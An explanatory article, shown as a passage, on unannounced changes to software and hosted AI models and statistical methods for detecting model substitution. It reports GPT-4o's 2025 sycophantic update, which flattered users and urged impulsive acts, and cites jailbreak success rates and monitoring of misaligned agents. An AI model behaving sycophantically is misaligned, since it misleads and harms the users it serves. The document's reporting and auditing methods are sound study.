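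Each file takes up a negligible amount of space, about 350 bytes. Hanff objects that installing one company's app changed other companies' browsers. The file alone doesn't give Claude control of a browser, which also requires a matching extension. But a user who later installs the extension may not realise that the other half of the connection is already there. Hanff called the files "spyware" in the title of his original post. That overstates the facts in his later summary, which describes a permission prepared in advance but no data collection. His figure of about three million affected devices is an estimate, as Anthropic doesn't publish exact numbers.

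### Recall becomes opt-in

A vendor can deliver a feature through an update and still let the user decide whether to turn it on, as Microsoft does with Recall. Recall regularly saves images of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable, so the user can find, say, a web page they saw last week. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default on a new class of PCs.

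Security researchers soon showed that other software on the same computer could read the text Recall had stored, which might include private messages or bank details. In June, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and postponed its release. It began a general rollout in April 2025 through a Windows update. Users had to turn on image saving, and had to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, to view the images.

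The update still put Recall's code on the computers of people who didn't want it. But because Recall is now off by default, people who never look at the setting have no archive of their screen. Under the original plan, they would have had one without knowing it. Leaving the feature off is the safer default because it can record almost anything a person does on a computer.

### How one faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers

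Fast automatic updates can also spread a fault before anyone notices it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, so Falcon read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had already affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

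Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind the latest Falcon release so that others would discover any problems first. This didn't protect them, because the choice applied only to new versions of the program, not to its configuration files. Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Windows)* similarly warns administrators that browser components keep updating even after they turn off browser updates. An operator that pins a version could easily believe that nothing will change, even though other parts of the software can still update.

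If CrowdStrike had staged the rollout, sending the file to 1% of those computers first and waiting for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers control over when and where they receive them. But Falcon uses the files to recognise new attacks, so a customer that waits a day to avoid a faulty file goes without the latest protection for that day.

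Staged rollouts probably work less well for AI features. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but an assistant that occasionally summarises a contract wrongly may look fine in the vendor's statistics. To catch such errors, the vendor would have to decide in advance what to measure and wait long enough for them to appear.

### When refusing a feature means refusing a patch

Chrome 148, which Google released in May 2026, fixed 127 security flaws, according to heise online. It also gave websites a new way to send requests directly to the local AI model. An organisation that delayed the update to review the AI feature would have left its staff exposed to those flaws in the meantime.

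Administrators can refuse some changes and accept others. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* describes three settings for feature flags: accept everything, accept only critical fixes, or accept nothing. Together with the other controls, these settings give an administrator the following choices.

| What the administrator blocks | What this keeps out | What else the organisation loses |
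|---|---|---|
| All browser updates | New versions of Chrome | Security patches |
| Component updates | The AI model and various other components | Possibly urgent fixes, though certificate-revocation lists still arrive |
| All changes by feature flag | Experiments and gradual launches | Fixes and rollbacks that Google sends by flag |
| All changes by feature flag except critical fixes | Experiments and gradual launches | Earlier access to new features |
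| The local AI model | The model | Features that depend on it |

The broad controls are the dangerous ones because they can also delay critical security fixes. Microsoft gives this warning about turning off component updates in Edge, which has the same setting as Chrome because it is also based on Chromium. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes recommended settings, advises organisations to leave Chrome's component updates on, according to Tenable's reproduction of its benchmark. The US defence guide calls for blocking the AI model. An administrator can follow both only because Google provides a separate policy for the model. Edge also has this policy, and Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* states that Edge downloads its model unless an administrator forbids it, in which case it deletes any existing copy.

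Narrow controls work only if the vendor labels its changes properly. A "critical fixes only" setting relies on Google to decide what is critical. A policy for one model does not cover the next AI feature, which may arrive in an ordinary browser update without its own policy. Administrators who want the patches in that update must then accept the feature too, at least until the vendor provides a way to turn it off. An EU rule will require makers of many digital products to separate security updates from feature updates where technically feasible.

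Even completely separating AI features from security updates wouldn't resolve every case, because some AI features are also security features. For example, Chrome's on-device scam detection uses Gemini Nano, so a person who turns off on-device AI to stop websites from running a language model on their computer also loses that protection.

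## How hosted models change behind the same name

Chrome's local AI model leaves files on the user's computer, where Hanff could find them. Most AI products instead use hosted models, which run on the vendor's servers, so an operator has no files to inspect. The operator sends a request that names a model and gets an answer back. Several layers of software handle the request, and the vendor can change most of them without changing the model's name.

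### From request to answer

Suppose the company that sells the email assistant asks a hosted model to draft a reply to a customer. The model vendor's system first looks up the model's name, which may be an alias, to find the version it currently stands for. In some products, a router then picks a model for that message. The vendor may add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the user's own. A safety filter may check the request. A reasoning-effort setting influences how long the model works, and a list of tools determines whether it can do things like search the web. Finally, the serving software runs the model's weights on the vendor's chips and turns the output into text, which may go through another filter.

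Choosing a snapshot protects an operator from changes in only some of these layers.

| Layer that changes | What an operator might notice | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Answers differ in style, quality or cost from one day to the next | Yes |
| Routing | Similar requests get answers of different quality or speed | Usually, if the operator calls the model directly; not in an app that switches models itself |
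| System prompt | Answers become shorter, longer or differently worded | No, though operators who write their own prompt avoid much of the problem |
| Safety filter | New refusals, or conversations that stop | No |
| Reasoning effort | Faster but weaker answers, or slower and dearer ones | Only if the operator also sets the effort |
| Tools | Failed calls, missing features or new kinds of action | No |
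| Model weights | Almost any change in behaviour | Yes |
| Serving software | Odd errors, often in only some of the answers | No |

Changes to filters and tools get less attention than new models, but they can matter as much to an operator. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced monitoring that checks for signs of misaligned behaviour while an agent works and can stop a conversation for review. If an agent halts halfway through a job, the operator has to work out whether the model, the monitor or the operator's own code caused it.

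On October 30, OpenAI changed a default in its service for building agents. The service now condenses long conversations while the agent keeps working, which may increase the operator's bill. Operators who know about the change can switch back. In ChatGPT, OpenAI removed canvas, an editor for documents and code, from its GPT-5.5 models, although paying users could still open it with older models for a while.

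### What happened to "Latest" in ChatGPT

The "Latest" option in ChatGPT's model menu is an alias. According to OpenAI, when GPT-6 rolled out in October 2026, people who had selected "Latest" moved to the new model with the same effort setting, while those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on GPT-5.6.

Suppose two colleagues were using GPT-5.6 Sol in September, but one had selected "Latest" and the other had selected the model by name. They got the same model until the rollout reached them, and then their answers began to differ. This could have happened even if neither had any view about future updates. The second colleague had in effect pinned the model, though only loosely, because "GPT-5.6 Sol" isn't a dated version.

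The first colleague also got a new capability called Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT mix text with visuals and interactive elements when it runs GPT-6. A setting on the website reduces the visual elements but doesn't guarantee text-only answers.

OpenAI uses the name "GPT-6" for more than one model. GPT-6 Sol handles most effort levels, while GPT-6 Astra handles the highest, called Pro. Subscribers to the $200 plan who reach their weekly Pro limit are automatically switched to GPT-5.6, a model from the previous generation, at medium effort.

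Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API (the interface for other companies' software) face similar changes. After the August update, OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" again on October 7 and November 24. But an alias doesn't necessarily point to the newest version. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a member listed the snapshot behind each alias. The name "gpt-4o" pointed to a version from August 2024, although a November 2024 version existed.

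### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to measure how much a model can change while keeping the same name is now three years old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some of the results for GPT-4 are below.

| Task | March | June |
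|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counted the "happy numbers" in a range correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that ran after removal of any non-code text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered questions that required several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
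| Gave an opinion when a survey question asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions it was supposed to refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered those questions when given a "jailbreak" prompt | 78.0% | 31.0% |

(A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. A jailbreak prompt tries to trick a model out of its restrictions.)

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on both mathematical tasks, with its accuracy on primes rising from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some journalists nevertheless asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou cautioned it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

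Narayanan and Kapoor raised the main objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in its first and most expensive round of training, from its behaviour, which later, cheaper training can easily change. In their view, the study showed only a change in behaviour.

The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the models on 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. The apparent collapse in GPT-4's accuracy was mostly a change in which answer it guessed, whether or not the number was prime.

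Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. The figures in the table come from this revised version, and the drop is still large. But the new composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factors below 30. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used such a simple rule, but its score is weak evidence that it could test for primes.

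The objection about code is stronger, because in June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running as delivered. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. Formatting also explains some of the gains. In March, GPT-4 found correct answers to some of the search questions but wrote them in a form the surrounding software couldn't read, so they counted as failures.

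The happy-number result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the test. The researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, and it did so in March but not in June. Without that request, its accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the June version was no worse at answering straight away. It had stopped following an instruction that greatly improved its accuracy in March. The experiment doesn't show whether it could still have solved the problems with a different prompt.

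Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the difference between lost ability and changed behaviour may not matter much to an operator. In another test, GPT-4 had to give a yes-or-no answer inside square brackets. It followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had begun to capitalise the answer. Software that looks for "[yes]" will miss "[Yes]", regardless of the model's ability.

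The ordinary randomness of language models does not alone explain the change. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the survey questions between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

An operator that had pinned the March snapshot would have avoided all these changes, but the jailbreak prompt would have kept working 78% of the time instead of 31%.

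### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. User approval was surely the wrong evidence to use, since people tend to like flattery.

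OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes included too little information about them. After two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, the company concluded on Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A person who used ChatGPT all week could have had the old GPT-4o, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again, all under the same name.

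Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch and to announce model updates in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not". The following week, 9to5Google (2025) noted that Google had also updated Gemini 2.5 Pro without any sign of the change in the Gemini app.

### Safety routing in September 2025

The next dispute over GPT-4o was about switching models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI started testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or GPT-5. The switch was temporary, so a later message could go back to the model the user had chosen.

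OpenAI had mentioned the idea before, but users reacted strongly when they noticed its effects in their own chats. OpenAI responded with an explanation instead of a rollback. Willison quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained the system and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Safety routing is reasonable, because a person in distress may need a more careful answer than their preferred model gives. But disclosing a switch on request helps only people who already suspect one. Others might conclude that GPT-4o itself had become colder.

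### Faults on Claude's servers in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude got worse answers because of faults in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
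- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, disturbed the selection of the next word. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error began on August 5, when it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary. It later reached about 30% of Claude Code users.

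Anthropic first reported a fault that had affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It opened a wider investigation in early September, about a month after the routing error began. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it find and separate the bugs. By September 12 it had fixed or worked around all the causes it had identified, and on September 17 it published its technical account.

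Using a snapshot would not have protected operators from these faults, because two identical requests to the same version of Sonnet 4 could reach different servers, and only one might get a bad answer. An operator who repeated a failed request to investigate it might have seen nothing wrong. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so there are more places where such faults can arise.

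Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is true, the answers had got worse, as users complained, but not through a deliberate effort to save resources, as some suspected. The company promised more sensitive tests, tests in more places and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

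The following spring, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and mentions telling users about only one of them.

| Change | In force (2026) | Notice at the time | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | A message in the product, with reasons | Default raised again |
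| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | None described | Bug fixed |
| New system prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | None described | Instruction removed |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon complained, so Anthropic added start-up notices and a more visible control to remind them they could choose a higher setting. Most kept the default anyway, as people usually do, and Anthropic eventually restored the higher default.

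The second change was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, one showed a 3% drop in performance.

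Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems. It credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples with identifying them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files.

None of these changes altered the model's weights or affected Anthropic's API. A company that used Claude Opus 4.6 through the API could have tested it every day and found no decline, while its programmers were getting worse results from the same model in Claude Code. An operator therefore needs to test the product its staff use as well as the model.

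Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits to make amends. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt with each model, to gradually introduce changes that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

A similar fault occurred at OpenAI in September 2026. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and three days later it recorded fixing a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It didn't say who had found the bug. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. Any image tests they had run in those three days had partly measured the bug.

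### How much notice vendors give

Vendors promise more notice before retiring a model than before changing the systems around it. As of late 2026, the three largest Western vendors have the following policies.

| Vendor | Names that stay with one version | Names that can move | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Aliases such as "chat-latest", which OpenAI updates regularly | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews |
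| Anthropic | Dated snapshots, and undated names for newer models | Undated names for some older models | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | Stable versions, which "usually don't change" | "Latest" aliases, with 2 weeks' notice by email | 2 weeks for previews |

Google warns that a "latest" alias can point to a stable, preview or experimental release. Google's cloud platform also offers aliases that update automatically, but these always point to a stable model. An operator could easily confuse the two kinds of alias, and only the first kind can move a product onto an experimental model.

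Under OpenAI's general rule, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 should get six months' notice before they leave the API, though the company allows itself to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its recent practice seems to fall short of that minimum. On October 14, 2026, it announced that both models would leave the API on January 14, 2027, only three months later. OpenAI may classify them differently, but it gives no explanation alongside the dates. GPT-5 received the full six months' notice.

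Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it gives before retiring a model. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models. The current *Model deprecations* sets the minimum at 60 days, and recent notice periods have been close to that. On November 23, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, exactly 60 days later. Operators get an earlier hint because Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually about a year after release.

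Customers may also not receive the notice. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. OpenAI includes the shutdown date in data that software can read, so an operator can set up an automatic warning.

People who use ChatGPT directly have had less protection than developers. OpenAI suddenly removed GPT-4o from the app in August 2025, but developers kept access to it. When Altman brought it back, he promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to Willison. OpenAI later gave 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026). In May 2026, the company announced longer sunset periods for two models, 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

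### Why vendors change models quietly

Sometimes a vendor has to change a model without warning. If OpenAI had given two weeks' notice before withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o, people would have spent two more weeks using a model that encouraged impulsive decisions. A filter that blocks a new kind of attack is also too urgent to delay. But urgency only justifies skipping advance notice, and the vendor can still explain the change the next day.

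Cost is another reason, because a model that reasons for longer uses more computing power, and vendors continually adjust how much of it they use for each answer. Two of the three changes to Claude Code were partly meant to save time or computing power. Such changes can help users by making their usage limits last longer, but vendors have less reason to publicize a saving that might lower quality.

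Vendors also need to test changes on real users. They give two versions to different groups and compare the results, and people who know they have the new version may judge it differently. A short test on a small group is hard to object to, but tests can involve consequential changes, as safety routing did, and users have no way to tell an experiment from a fault.

Often, though, the vendor doesn't expect anyone to notice. OpenAI thought the April update was too subtle to announce, and Anthropic found no problem when it tested the instruction to write less. Vendors therefore decide whether to give notice based on the same tests that failed to detect the problem. A rule requiring notice only of significant changes would not have covered either case, because neither company thought its change was significant.

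### Why a pinned model eventually has to go

Pinning protects an operator only until the vendor retires the version. Anthropic says it retires old models because they take up computing capacity that it could use for new ones. In an email that *Deprecation notice* reproduces, OpenAI instead cited reliability and making it simpler to choose a model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer repeat or extend their studies once a model is retired. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again someday, but that doesn't help a company whose product stops working when its model is retired.

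On the retirement date, requests to the old model fail, so an operator that ignored the notices has an outage, which is easy to detect. Finding time to assess the replacement is harder. Suppose the email assistant's vendor needs four weeks to test a new model and its largest customer then needs six weeks to approve it. That is 70 days, ten more than Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice. The vendor must start the review before Anthropic announces the retirement, skip part of the review, or switch models before the review is finished.

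The replacement may not accept the same settings either. Many developers lower a model's "temperature" to make its answers less random. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a developer sets temperature to anything but the default, and the version of the API dated October 21, 2026 removes the setting. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model with prompts instead. An operator that lowered the temperature on Opus 4.5 to keep answers consistent loses both that safeguard and the model it had tested when it switches.

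Companies with fine-tuned models have an even harder task. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have trained further on their own examples. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will therefore stop working on January 14, 2027. Eight days earlier, OpenAI will stop letting even existing customers create new ones through its self-service platform. Companies that rely on one will have to get the same results from a standard model, ask OpenAI about dedicated capacity or go elsewhere.

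OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which is about 17 months newer and, unlike GPT-4.1, is a reasoning model. An operator may have kept GPT-4.1 because it did one job predictably and the operator didn't need anything more capable. Operators who want to keep a model for as long as they like have to run one whose weights they can download, and then find and fix its faults themselves.

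## How outsiders detect an unannounced model change

An operator that rents a hosted model can't inspect its weights, so it has to look for changes in the model's answers. The answers are partly random because the model normally draws each word from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different replies. One odd reply therefore proves very little. A tester instead collects samples of answers at two different times and works out how likely it is that one unchanged system produced both.

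A test for an unannounced model change can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Testers usually set the false-alarm rate (the significance level) in advance, often at 5%, and then collect enough answers to have a good chance of detecting a real change. That chance is called the test's power.

What the tester wants to know also matters. The company behind the email assistant might ask whether the model has changed since last month, whether its cloud host is really running the advertised model, or whether the assistant has become more likely to obey instructions hidden in an incoming email. These questions can have different answers. A host that has run a cheaper model since the first day will show no change, and an assistant built on the genuine, unchanged model can still become less safe if the vendor loosens a filter.

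### Repeating a fixed set of questions

The most obvious method is to keep a set of prompts with known good answers, run it on a schedule and compare the scores. The number of prompts needed depends on how small a decline the tester wants to catch. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, each run needs about this many:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 gives 5% significance and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 independent prompts per run. For a fall from 90% to 88%, it gives about 3,800. An operator with 100 prompts could easily see its score drop from 90% to 85% by chance.

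Reusing the same prompts helps because the tester can focus on the ones whose results changed. If 7% of prompts go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the score falls by five points, and about 280 prompts are enough to detect the drop.

Frequent testing increases both false alarms and costs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will raise about 18 alarms a year even if the vendor never changes the model, so it is worth repeating a failed test before complaining. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called DailyBench that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

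A single score can also hide changes that matter. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, referring the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the email company runs 1,000 test emails before and after an update, and the assistant now sends 20 replies that it used to hold for approval. The share is 2%, even if the replies are as well written as before. The new outcomes may be better, but the company now knows which 20 replies to read. The measure can't detect a worse reply that leads to the same type of outcome, so the company also has to check the quality of the answers.

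A fixed test set directly measures the abilities its owner chose to include, but nothing else, which is partly why OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Tracking log probabilities

Tests that check only whether a model has changed can be much cheaper. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so a token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69. If an update raises that chance to 52%, the log probability becomes −0.65. A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need nearly 10,000 answers from each version of the model to detect this change reliably. Access to the log probabilities greatly reduces the number needed.

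Some APIs return these numbers for the most likely tokens. They fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches with other people's, and successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each number as a noisy measurement. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, record the log probabilities and repeat. Later they collect a second sample of the same size and calculate:

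**S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|**

If "Hello" averaged −0.70 before and −0.90 after, and "Hi" averaged −1.60 before and −1.30 after, then the average absolute change is S = (0.20 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.25. To find out whether 0.25 is unusually large, the tester runs a permutation test. They pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups, calculate S, and repeat this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give an S of 0.25 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

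The researchers built a benchmark, TinyChange, to test this. They altered five open-weight models in 58 ways each, for example by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding noise. The detection score below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
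|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test (described below) | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. They also reliably revealed the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were deleted. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that alters the weights only slightly.

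The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high alarm threshold, so the method probably missed some smaller changes.

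The test's main limitation is that most endpoints don't return the log probabilities it requires. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make the test harder, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. And because the test measures only one token, it can miss changes that affect only later ones, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

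### Prompts with two tied answers

A newer method needs only the model's text output, generated at a low temperature setting. If the model's internal scores for two tokens differ by d, the odds of picking the higher-scoring one are e^(d/T) to 1 at temperature T. With d = 0.01, the odds are about 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.001. So at low temperature, a tiny change to two nearly tied scores can make the model pick the same token almost every time.

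In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) send many very short prompts to a model three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check. If one of a prompt's baseline answers no longer appears, the model has probably changed. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time by chance, which is a good reason to use five prompts instead of one.

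On an extended version of TinyChange, the method scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. In a trial that checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. One of them appears in Together AI's public change log. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks of the inexpensive endpoints in the trial would have cost an average of 52 cents a year.

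In a separate search of 131 endpoints, about a quarter had no suitable prompts, or only prompts that needed costly extra reasoning. The method also fails when a model reasons before answering and the API hides that reasoning. It works best at temperature zero, a setting that Anthropic's newer models don't accept.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A tester who only compares a model with an earlier baseline can't tell whether that baseline was the advertised model. The host may already have quantized the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, or replaced it altogether. To check, the tester needs a reference, such as their own copy of an open-weight model.

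Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to the reference, several times each. They then count how many token positions match between pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, answers should match just as often across the two samples as within each of them. The test statistic is:

**matches within the reference sample + matches within the service's sample − 2 × matches between the samples**

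Each term is an average over pairs. If answers match in 12 positions on average within each sample but only 9 between them, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, while for identical models it should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.)

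In summer 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for under $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than another model would have.

The test can also use an earlier sample from the same service as its reference. This makes it usable for closed models such as GPT and Claude, but it shows only whether the service has changed, not whether it was genuine to begin with.

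If a test sends the same prompt ten times, a dishonest host might notice and route those requests to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt once. They generate 100 answers to it on their own copy of the model, score all the answers by how typical they are of that copy, and record where the service's answer ranks. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If too many fall near one end, the service is probably running a different model.

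The rank-based test did better than the equality test on most kinds of change, including hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its restrictions. But neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization, a mild form of compression. For Gemma and Mistral models, the rank-based test flagged this change about 5% of the time, roughly its false-alarm rate.

A detected difference doesn't prove cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that the equality test flagged one host every time because its API left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the host 21% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that system prompts added by honest providers can distort answers enough to cause false positives in text-based tests. It also notes that many services discard the text when a model calls a tool. An assistant that sends an email may therefore leave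 little text to test.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They conclude that text-based tests need many queries and still miss subtle substitutions, and that log-probability methods fail because of ordinary server noise. The second conclusion seems to conflict with the TinyChange results, but the two may involve different comparisons. Noise is probably a bigger problem when a tester compares a host's servers with their own computer than when they compare one endpoint with its own earlier outputs.

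### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A host could also send a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model and charge full price for all of them. In a sample of 200 answers, about 180 would still come from the advertised model, so the averages would barely move. Differences in temperature and other settings among honest hosts can move the averages more than this substitution does.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tell the two apart by looking at individual answers. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few very unusual ones. Their method works as follows:

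1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and feeds the answers through its own copy of the advertised model to get the probability of every token.
2. For each answer, it adds up the negative log probabilities, subtracts the total expected from a typical answer and divides by the standard deviation. The result, z, measures how unusual the answer is.
3. It finds the temperature at which the z values average about zero across all 200 answers. This removes most of the shift caused by honest settings.
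4. It counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with the highest one that honest settings would normally produce.

In one set of tests with short answers that limit was 7, so eight or more unusual answers out of 200 raised the alarm.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the genuine answers with answers from cheaper models, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 tests. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

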